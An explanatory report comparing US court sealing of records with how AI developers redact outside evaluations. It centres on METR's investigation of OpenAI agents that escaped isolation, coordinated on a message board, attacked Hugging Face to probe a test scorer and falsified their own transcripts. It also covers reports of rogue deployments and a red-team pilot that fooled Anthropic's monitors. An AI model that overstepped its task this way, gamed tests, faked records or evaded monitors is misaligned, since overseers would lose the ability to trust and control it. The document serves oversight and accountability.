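| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Requests that the other side opposed | About 7% |
| Requests that both sides openly supported | 18% |
| Requests with no visible response | About 75% |
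| Requests granted in full, in the orders read by hand | 96% |
| Orders that cited any legal standard | Just under half |
| Orders that tried to apply the law to the facts | 10% |
| Orders with a specific factual finding | 3% |
| Orders that sealed entire filings | More than half |
| Requests refused because redaction or another narrower step would do | Under 1% |

Using software, the researchers found that judges refused about 11% of requests, compared with 2.4% when they checked by hand. They think the lower figure is more accurate. About 15% of the entries that the software identified as sealing orders were something else, and judges probably refuse other kinds of requests more often. Even by the software's count, about 12% of the judges who had ruled on at least ten requests had never refused one.

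When judges cited a standard, they most often cited the lower one, "good cause". Some courts allow good cause for certain filed records, so the researchers removed the Eleventh Circuit and discovery disputes from the sample. At summary judgment, where the public's claim to see the documents is especially strong, 32% of orders still relied on good cause. Judges also didn't seem to be stricter when a case was about an injury. They granted 98% of requests in tort cases, which include lawsuits over dangerous products, and 95% in other cases.

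These figures have limits. The researchers followed each case for only three years and their data end in 2014, so they could not detect any change since then. They could also have missed cases in which the court sealed the docket entries themselves. A high approval rate does not prove that judges are careless, because lawyers may ask for sealing only when they have a good reason. The researchers accept that even a 99% approval rate could be consistent with careful judging.

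Their case therefore rests mainly on the text of the orders. Appeals courts require a judge to explain a seal even if nobody objects, and very few of these orders included an explanation. That is good evidence that judges were ignoring the rules, but weaker evidence that they were sealing the wrong documents. A judge might read a document closely, find a real trade secret and then sign a one-line order. The study did not measure how many of the hidden documents deserved protection, or how many people were harmed by the secrecy.

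If judges still handle sealing requests as they did then, the line-by-line ruling on Anthropic's documents was very unusual, and a developer in a less prominent lawsuit could expect much less scrutiny.

### Why hardly anyone objects

Over-sealing usually starts long before anyone files a document. Stokes (2026) describes how this happens in *Why Are Judges Hiding Judicial Records from the Public?*, drawing on more than 25 years as a litigator, including service on a court-appointed "Seal Team" that tried to settle secrecy disputes in one very large case. Under a typical protective order, each side stamps its own documents "confidential". A company may have to hand over millions of pages, and paying lawyers to find the few sensitive passages costs far more than stamping everything. Parties are rarely penalized for overusing the stamp.

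Documents marked confidential usually stay confidential when they reach the court. Suppose an injured customer's lawyer wants to attach a confidential memo to a motion. To file it openly, the lawyer would have to ask for the other side's consent or the judge's permission weeks ahead, which would reveal what evidence the motion will use. Filing it under seal is a nuisance, but it gets the memo in front of the judge, which is all the client needs.

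Plaintiffs and their lawyers also have financial reasons not to oppose sealing. Lawyers for injured people usually work for a share of the payout and earn nothing extra by winning a fight over public access. Their clients may have medical bills and not want to antagonize a company that is about to make an offer. A lawyer who settled a case over the drug Zomax, and agreed to hide information about its risks, said that the companies "have a gun to your head". Engstrom and colleagues call the usual result "shadow consent", meaning that the other side never agrees to the seal but doesn't contest it.

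The judge is then supposed to protect the public's interest without help from either party. American judges are used to choosing between competing arguments, but here they often hear only one. They also have crowded dockets, and some believe their job is to settle the dispute in front of them, not to inform the public. Local court rules can further reduce scrutiny. In Nebraska, a party doesn't need to ask for a seal if a protective order already covers the document, although the appeals court for that region requires the "most compelling reasons" for sealing a court record.

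Outsiders can object, as Barber did, but only if they learn of the request. Another law professor, Elizabeth Rowe, found that outsiders stepped in to oppose sealing in fewer than 0.3% of the cases with such requests. When both parties accept the sealing and no outsider steps in, nobody appeals, so the courts that wrote the strict rules rarely see how trial judges apply them.

### The 2026 rule proposal and other remedies

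In July 2026, Engstrom asked the committee that drafts the federal rules of civil procedure to adopt a national rule on sealing, either as a new Rule 5.3 or as part of the existing Rule 5. The proposal would also add a sentence to Rule 26(c) saying that a protective order does not authorize anyone to seal court filings. As in the Northern District of California, whoever wants a seal would have to justify it passage by passage. The other side's consent would not be enough. The judge would have to explain the decision in a written order and state whether the seal expires on a given date. Anyone could oppose a request or challenge an existing seal without first asking to join the lawsuit, and in either case the party that wants secrecy would have to justify it.

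The proposal would deal with much of what went wrong in the Remington case. But the judge could still leave a seal in place "until further order", which might mean forever if nobody asked to lift it. A 2020 proposal by the law professor Eugene Volokh and two advocacy groups would have ended seals 60 days after a case ended unless someone renewed them. It would also have made judges wait a week before ruling on a sealing request, so that outsiders had time to object.

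The committee did not adopt that plan and dropped the subject in late 2025, partly because of a belief that judges already understood the difference between protective orders and seals, which would have made a new rule unnecessary. The study seriously weakens that argument. However, it also reports that judges routinely ignore the clear wording of Rule 26(c), so they might not obey a new rule either.

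For that reason, Engstrom and colleagues also want to pay people to object to sealing. In class actions, someone who objects to a bad settlement and gets it improved can often recover legal fees. A similar arrangement could give journalists and nonprofits a reason to look for unjustified seals. But class actions have also attracted professional objectors, who threaten to delay a settlement unless they are paid to withdraw. A fee for unsealing would need rules about who pays and whether the released document has to matter to the public.

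The study's third remedy is better training for judges. Stanford Law School's *Sealing Order Reform* (2026), a policy brief based on the study, also suggests that appeals courts spot-check sealing orders. Training might help judges who have misunderstood the standard, but it would not give them more time or an argument against sealing.

Stokes suggests several ways to make secrecy more expensive or less complete. Courts could fine lawyers for frivolous requests, such as one by Blue Cross Blue Shield's lawyers to seal excerpts from a book about the company that anyone could buy on Amazon. In large cases, a judge could appoint a specialist to review the documents and bill the side that wants them hidden. Protective orders could also let lawyers send safety records to the responsible government agency, so that it could learn of a danger while the documents stayed confidential. The US road safety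 agency issued guidance in 2016 that allows for this.

### The case for leaving it to judges

Opponents of stricter rules have a reasonable case, especially about discovery. Jaffe argues that protective orders help manufacturers hand over internal documents without losing their trade secrets. If a company expected everything it handed over to become public, it would fight each request, and injured people would wait longer for the evidence. Stokes agrees that broad protective orders are a sensible way to begin a large case.

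Confidentiality can also help people settle. A company may pay one family more if the amount won't become the starting point for later claims, and the family may want privacy too. Even Cebull accepted this argument for the settlement agreement itself, and Barber had not asked to see its terms.

Judges can also read only so much. The Seventh Circuit has said that requiring a separate decision on every document could be too burdensome in a case with thousands. Arthur Miller, a law professor who opposed earlier reforms, argued that courts exist to resolve private disputes, not to generate information for the public, and that judges should keep their discretion to balance the interests in each case. A mistaken disclosure now does more harm than it did when reporters had to visit the courthouse, because a document can spread online within hours of its release.

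These are good reasons to keep unfiled documents and settlement amounts confidential, but much weaker reasons to hide safety evidence that someone has asked a judge to rely on. Discretion is also valuable only if judges use it, and an order with no reasons gives an appeals court little to review. Judges would have less to read if companies asked to seal less. In one case described by Engstrom and colleagues, a trial judge let the parties seal 8,000 pages. When the parties had to defend the seal on appeal, they tried to protect only one page.

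### What this means for AI disclosure rules

In an AI evaluation, as with an unopposed sealing request, there may be nobody to argue for disclosure. The developer wants to keep some findings private. The evaluator already has the results and may need the company's goodwill to be invited back, so it has little to gain from contesting a redaction. A law could require developers to withhold findings only for compelling reasons, but it would probably change very little if developers applied that test themselves and nobody else saw their decisions. Developers would have even less reason than judges to be strict, because they would be protecting their own secrets.

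A disclosure rule therefore needs someone who is willing to object, has no stake in the developer's approval, and knows that something is missing. In the Remington case, Barber could challenge the last 18 documents because the court had by then published a list of what it was still withholding.

The developer should also have to give a written reason for each redaction, specific enough for someone to test. Otherwise the reasons may become boilerplate. When Engstrom and colleagues examined 40 of the requests that had led to the barest sealing orders, more than half cited a legal standard, but almost always only by mentioning a local rule in passing. Remington's one argument about its settlement might also have succeeded if nobody had compared it with the dates on the documents.

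## METR's reports on the Hugging Face incident and on four AI companies

In August 2026, METR published a report on the Hugging Face incident after agreeing that OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from it. Three months earlier, METR had published a report on four AI companies, including OpenAI, none of which had the right to approve it. Both reports relied on confidential material, so comparing them helps show how much the terms of publication matter. The Hugging Face report gives readers a clearer idea of what is missing than the earlier report does, even though OpenAI could redact it.

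### Six days at OpenAI

The incident began in early July with a routine test, in which OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Many of them found a way to exchange messages through shared internal software, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible and told the public the next day.

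On July 29, OpenAI and METR agreed on an outside investigation of how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at the company. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they instead spent six days there over three visits, mainly because the first sets of data were incomplete.

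OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote along the way, and later added about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much the search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify the writer of only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

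METR had already asked for broader data on August 3. OpenAI initially preferred to go ahead without it, saying it would take much longer to assemble, but provided a much fuller set for the third visit. The investigators then had about 1,300 transcripts and repeated their check. They traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to an agent in the set. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. An evaluator can therefore test whether a developer has handed over enough data, even if the developer chooses what to provide.

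The investigators also received the contents of the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

The investigators were never able to query the unreleased research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset from staff.

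Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, so three people could not read them all. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had powered the other 5% of the agents. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving out a large amount of data and reporting nonexistent differences between datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as something harmless. METR saw no specific case of the model lying, but wasn't confident that METR would have noticed one.

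### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task. But their written reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer in the wrong way. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. METR believes that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. Early news coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,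 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal answers to the test.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7% of the set, contain a false record of something an agent did. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsifications. This is a problem for every evaluator who relies on transcripts to learn what an agent did.

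Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. One decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". An automated search of the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

OpenAI allowed METR to publish all of this, although much of it was unflattering to the company and its models. That is some evidence that OpenAI did not use its power over the report to remove everything unfavorable.

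### The questions OpenAI left out

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration and any attempts at concealment. The seventh, which OpenAI added, was whether the test had contributed to the behavior.

Impossible tasks probably contributed to the incident. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI's own analysis also supports this explanation. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the hardest 22% of the test. But the agreement excluded the question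 of how OpenAI's training had contributed.

It also excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's response.

On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what a full investigation would need. The table compares those requirements, as The Decoder reported them, with what the investigators got.

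| What METR said investigators would need | What they got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts covering most of the agents' activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
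| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, with publication four weeks after the agreement |

METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the August report fits that description much better.

OpenAI published its own report the same day, which supplied some of the missing information. The company disclosed that its agents had started leaving messages for each other during training in May, and that an internal team had noticed some of this activity around May 26. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to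 a faster response.

OpenAI made these disclosures itself, and they are probably more embarrassing for its managers than anything in METR's report. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not allow for checking its claims. The public therefore has only the company's own account of what its staff knew in May and June and why they let the testing continue.

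### Redactions and the summary statement

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and METR mentions no limit on OpenAI's reasons for redacting it. Under those terms, OpenAI could have removed a finding because it was unfavorable, which Dario Amodei's proposal for redactions would forbid.

Most of the redactions that METR describes were meant to protect intellectual property. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of one agent's name, and information about how it had trained and used the main model. Notes in the text mark each of these removals.

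The limit on quotations kept some evidence from readers. In one passage, an agent seemed unsure whether a new method of falsifying its transcript would fool the scorer. METR had not picked the passage as one of its 30 quotations and was too uncertain of its meaning to paraphrase it, so it gave only a brief description.

The report begins with a "redaction summary statement", which says that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". METR and OpenAI had tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. If OpenAI had removed something important and they could not agree on how to tell readers about it, the summary statement was supposed to reveal that the report had a serious gap, so that readers would know to be more cautious even if they never learned what was missing.

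That is a useful safeguard that other evaluators could easily copy, but it's not clear how well it would work in a real dispute. The agreement guaranteed METR the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, and OpenAI might have argued that a warning about a particular redaction went beyond that right.

The statement also doesn't rule out other, unmarked redactions by OpenAI that METR considered unimportant. Readers can't compare the two versions, so they have to trust METR's judgment. METR judged importance by the effect on its own conclusions about the seven agreed questions. A fact about OpenAI's slow response could matter a great deal to the public without affecting those conclusions.

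The exact instructions that OpenAI gave the agents are a good example. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report did not include them, and OpenAI did not respond to a question about the omission. METR's answer to the question about instructions summarizes them without quoting them. OpenAI may have removed the wording, or METR may have thought a summary was enough, and the redaction statement would be true in either case.

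Readers also can't learn from the statement about evidence that OpenAI never provided. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. If METR had published after the second visit, its report could have opened with the same statement and still missed one of the main findings.

### OpenAI's comments on the drafts

OpenAI sent METR four rounds of comments or redactions between August 2 and August 24. METR says it accepted redactions, made corrections, and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. It does not repeat its earlier assurance that OpenAI's review had left its tone unchanged, and says only that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

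Many of these changes may have been improvements. OpenAI's staff knew its systems much better than the visitors did and could have caught factual errors. METR also rewrote large parts of the report because it received new data. METR gives the date of each draft but does not list the edits, so outsiders can't tell corrected mistakes from any softened criticism.

METR is unusually frank about why it was accommodating. Its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it worried that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in after the next serious incident. It admits that these concerns affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report. Lawyers for injured customers often accept sealing for similar reasons.

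### Calls for investigators with more power

Some critics objected to calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI had set the dates, supplied the data and controlled the redactions, and could decline to invite METR back. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. If companies would not agree, they said, the law should require it for incidents above a certain severity. Others were alarmed that the investigators had used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack in which the same model had taken part, because this method could fail completely if AI models ever cooperated to hide their behavior.

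OpenAI had given reasons for some of the limits. It started the period on June 26 because an agent first gained administrator access to the shared internal software that day. It ended the period on July 13 because, it said, that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, and the transcripts suggest that the agents did lose access to Hugging Face's systems then. The period is sensible for a report about that attack, but OpenAI's reasons don't explain why outsiders shouldn't also examine the following week, when, according to OpenAI, its agents broke into more of its own systems.

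METR defended the arrangement as an excellent precedent. OpenAI had brought in outsiders during its own investigation, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had found. METR's defense of GPT-5.6 Sol was more limited. It thought a careful human with enough time would have made far fewer errors than the model, but that nobody could have studied so much data by hand in the time available.

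The critics are right that this investigation could not show whether OpenAI acted responsibly. It is much better evidence of what the agents did, because the investigators could measure how complete the transcripts were. The investigators also reached their own view of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. An agency with legal powers would help most with the questions OpenAI excluded, such as how its training produced the behavior and why its staff did not stop the test in June.

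### The Frontier Risk Report

In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape the companies' control. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. They also answered METR's detailed questionnaire.

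METR's main concern was a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

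METR tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR also collected examples of agents that knowingly went beyond what their users wanted. The Decoder counts 44 such incidents in the report, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover up what an agent had done. METR found some in public documents and others in its own tests, and companies privately reported the rest. Since each company could decide what to report, the count can't show how common this behavior is or which company has the biggest problem.

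When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack two months later fits this pattern quite well, because the agents went to extraordinary lengths mostly to get a passing score on a test.

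### Three weeks at Anthropic

One part of the report uses results from METR's March 2026 pilot at Anthropic, in which a METR researcher tested the company's monitoring from the inside. The researcher played a misbehaving agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort.

METR qualified that finding, saying the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a company could check it for signs of trouble. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for a current model to do what its researcher had done. Charnock and colleagues add that, according to METR, some of the weaknesses would have been hard to spot without detailed technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

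Whoever controls the emphasis of a report like this can change its meaning without altering any facts. Anthropic would have looked reckless if METR had left out the qualification, and most readers would have been reassured if Anthropic had been able to put the qualification in the headline and the successful attacks in an appendix. A right to correct errors and redact trade secrets would not justify either change.

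The pilot was also small, with one person examining only some of Anthropic's monitoring systems, and METR had only tentative plans for a follow-up. The pilot provides very little evidence about the other three companies, where METR had to rely on what they told it about their monitoring.

### A right to publish, with unmarked omissions

The four companies let METR publish the *Frontier Risk Report* without needing their approval, according to Charnock and colleagues. This was a major concession from OpenAI, whose standard testing contract requires its written approval for publication. Yet a few months later, OpenAI insisted on a broad right to redact the Hugging Face report.

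OpenAI has not explained the difference, but some reasons seem likely. In a report on four companies, each could expect its rivals to share the bad publicity. The Hugging Face report was about one company's agents breaking into another's systems, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. The report also relied on much more detailed evidence, including the raw reasoning of an unreleased model. OpenAI therefore had stronger grounds for secrecy in that case, but also more to be embarrassed about.

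METR had the right to publish without approval, but it did not publish everything it knew. The *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges that some supporting context is missing but does not mark each omission. A reader who finds a thinly supported claim therefore can't tell whether METR had little evidence for it or had to keep the evidence confidential.

Marking every omission could have revealed some of what METR was trying to protect. From a gap beside one company's name, its three competitors would learn which subject involved confidential information. Even a vague label can reveal information. In the Hugging Face report, METR replaced part of one agent's name with "big", and the surrounding text suggests that the missing part referred to the agent's unusually large budget for its task. With several companies' secrets in one document, METR would have had to check each label against what all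 their competitors already knew.

That is a reasonable argument against labeling every missing sentence, but METR could still have given the number and general type of omissions in each chapter, or said whether any of them affected its conclusions, as it did in August.

### How the two reports answer the five questions

| Question | Hugging Face investigation | *Frontier Risk Report* |
|---|---|---|
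| Who decides what stays secret? | OpenAI, for anything non-public beyond the agreed description of scope and terms | METR controlled the final text, but it was using the companies' confidential information |
| On what grounds? | The terms set no stated limit, and OpenAI mostly cited intellectual property | Readers see no reason for individual omissions |
| Who has to justify the secrecy? | OpenAI had no stated duty to, though it negotiated with METR over how to describe redactions | Probably the company, since it could not refuse to approve the report |
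| Can readers see that something is missing? | Yes, if METR thought it important, but smaller redactions may be invisible | Only from a general notice |
| Does the secrecy end, and can anyone challenge it? | METR describes no end date and no appeal | Neither METR's summary nor Charnock and colleagues mention an end date or an appeal |

Neither report would meet the standard that the federal court in California applied to Anthropic's documents, because no independent party ruled on the omissions. METR could read most of what OpenAI wanted to leave out of the August report, but it could not overrule the company.

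Charnock and colleagues conclude from the two cases that evaluators need clearer commitments about what they can disclose and a guarantee that a developer can't block their findings. Longer reports alone would not be enough, because OpenAI could have cut even the roughly 90-page Hugging Face report down to a description of its scope and terms.

METR did not face that outcome in August, but an evaluator with more damaging findings might. Under the terms of the *Frontier Risk Report*, an unhappy company could refuse to take part next time but could not stop METR from publishing what it had already found.

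## The dispute over publication rights for evaluators embedded in AI companies

In September 2026, a few weeks after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. These evaluators would see far more than they could publish, so the two sides had to agree on what to make public. The first contracts give evaluators more freedom than OpenAI's standard testing terms, but less than the companies' leaders had seemed to promise.

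### Promises and conditions in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, every frontier developer would host a team of embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because bank supervisors have state authority, whereas AI evaluators are there at the company's invitation. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals or for a law.

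Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", a phrase quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic could still redact findings on the four grounds Amodei would allow, but not because they were unfavorable. One of those grounds, commercial sensitivity, is broad, since almost any fact about an unreleased model could interest a competitor.

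On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access. Days after Amodei's statement, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signaled general support for embedded evaluators.

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which writes standards for outside testing. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff from METR, SecureBio and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. They asked for full editorial control and NDAs of limited scope. Under their terms, developers could redact material only to protect "critical interests" in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety.

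The signatories also wanted the redaction process to be "time-limited". They probably meant that a developer should have to request redactions by a deadline, so that it couldn't delay a report indefinitely. The phrase could also mean that the redactions themselves expire, so that readers eventually see the missing text. A contract would have to specify which meaning applies.

Some of the signatories' other conditions address the pressure on evaluators to accommodate AI companies. METR had admitted that its need for good relations with these companies affected how it wrote the Hugging Face report. The signatories wanted protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue even if an evaluator reached unflattering conclusions. They also wanted evaluators to be able to tell the public about disagreements among themselves or with the company's staff.

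Anthropic's first arrangement showed how hard the funding problem is. It chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would pay for the work itself, although the company thought pooled or government funding would be better. The letter's conditions allow payment that does not depend on the findings, but a firm that wants its contract renewed still has a reason not to contest redactions too hard.

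On September 21, Charnock and colleagues published a call for detailed quarterly reports, with the evaluator in editorial control. The developer would see each report first and have only a "narrowly defined" right to redact sensitive information. It would then publish a response saying which recommendations it intended to adopt and how. Even before a report was written, the developer would have to give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing any request for more information.

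OpenAI published its own principles the next day. Under these principles, developers could request redactions and would get time to fix problems before an evaluator published them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). OpenAI wanted outsiders to test its "safety claims", which it defined as specific assertions about a model's safety that can be checked against evidence. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately.

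Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on September 30, 2026, is based on the same idea. Evaluators would try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. If the developer publishes its claims in advance, readers can also notice when the result for one of them is missing. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also had a published list of questions, but an agreed list helps only if it includes the awkward questions.

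### The October negotiations

By early October, the companies were privately asking for more control than their public statements had suggested. On October 13, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies also worried that evaluators could learn secrets on site and take them to a rival.

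The companies and evaluators discussed two ways to prevent such leaks. Company employees could watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Either measure could weaken an evaluation. Staff may be less candid if a colleague is watching, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for direct one-on-one conversations. A ban on working at two companies could rule out experienced groups such as METR, whose *Frontier Risk Report* examined four developers, if it covered whole organizations. It would do less harm if it applied only to individuals.

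According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies still wanted strict control as late as October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models worked. New firms may well misread test results, and Anthropic should be able to correct them, which it could do by sending comments or, if the evaluator disagreed, by publishing a reply. A right of approval also lets it stop an accurate report. If Accenture counts as a new firm, Anthropic is paying an evaluator whose reports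 it can reject.

OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could tell readers if it had made large cuts. This differs significantly from its standard testing contract, which requires written approval for publication. OpenAI and evaluators could also disagree about which cuts are large, because a single deleted number could matter more than several pages of technical background.

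Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not share everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or included commercially sensitive information, such as details about computing power or training. Evaluators would examine this material and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

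### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees, cooling-off periods and publication. The four organizations do quite different work, so their publication rights matter in different ways.

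Apollo has the broadest assignment. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans to publish one report on training and another on the remaining questions. Under the main terms of the arrangement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

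METR will look for misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can sample saved versions of the model and records of its behavior, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed to another test of the company's monitoring.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not expect it to act as a watchdog.

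Transluce's six-week pilot, beginning in early December, examines OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the contract in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can request additional access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions, information that was unavailable to readers of most earlier evaluations.

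Many safety researchers thought the program fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

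### What OpenAI can keep out of the reports

Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". "Other non-public information" could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, much like OpenAI's redaction right in the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo's terms also allow OpenAI to remove confidential evidence, but they explicitly protect unfavorable findings. Transluce lists no such protection in its announcement.

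Transluce describes redaction as an important restriction and warns that it may be unable to share the full evidence for its claims, although the word "request" suggests that an evaluator could refuse. It can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, the part of the OpenAI Foundation's board that provides independent oversight. It can also go directly to the committee. Transluce does not explain who makes the final decision if the dispute continues.

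The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so its members can compare the public report with the original, which no outsider could do for METR's August report. This makes it harder for managers to hide a serious problem from the people who oversee them. But it is much weaker than review by a judge. The committee belongs to the organization whose secrets are at stake, and the announcement mentions no duty to explain its decisions publicly and no right for outsiders to challenge them.

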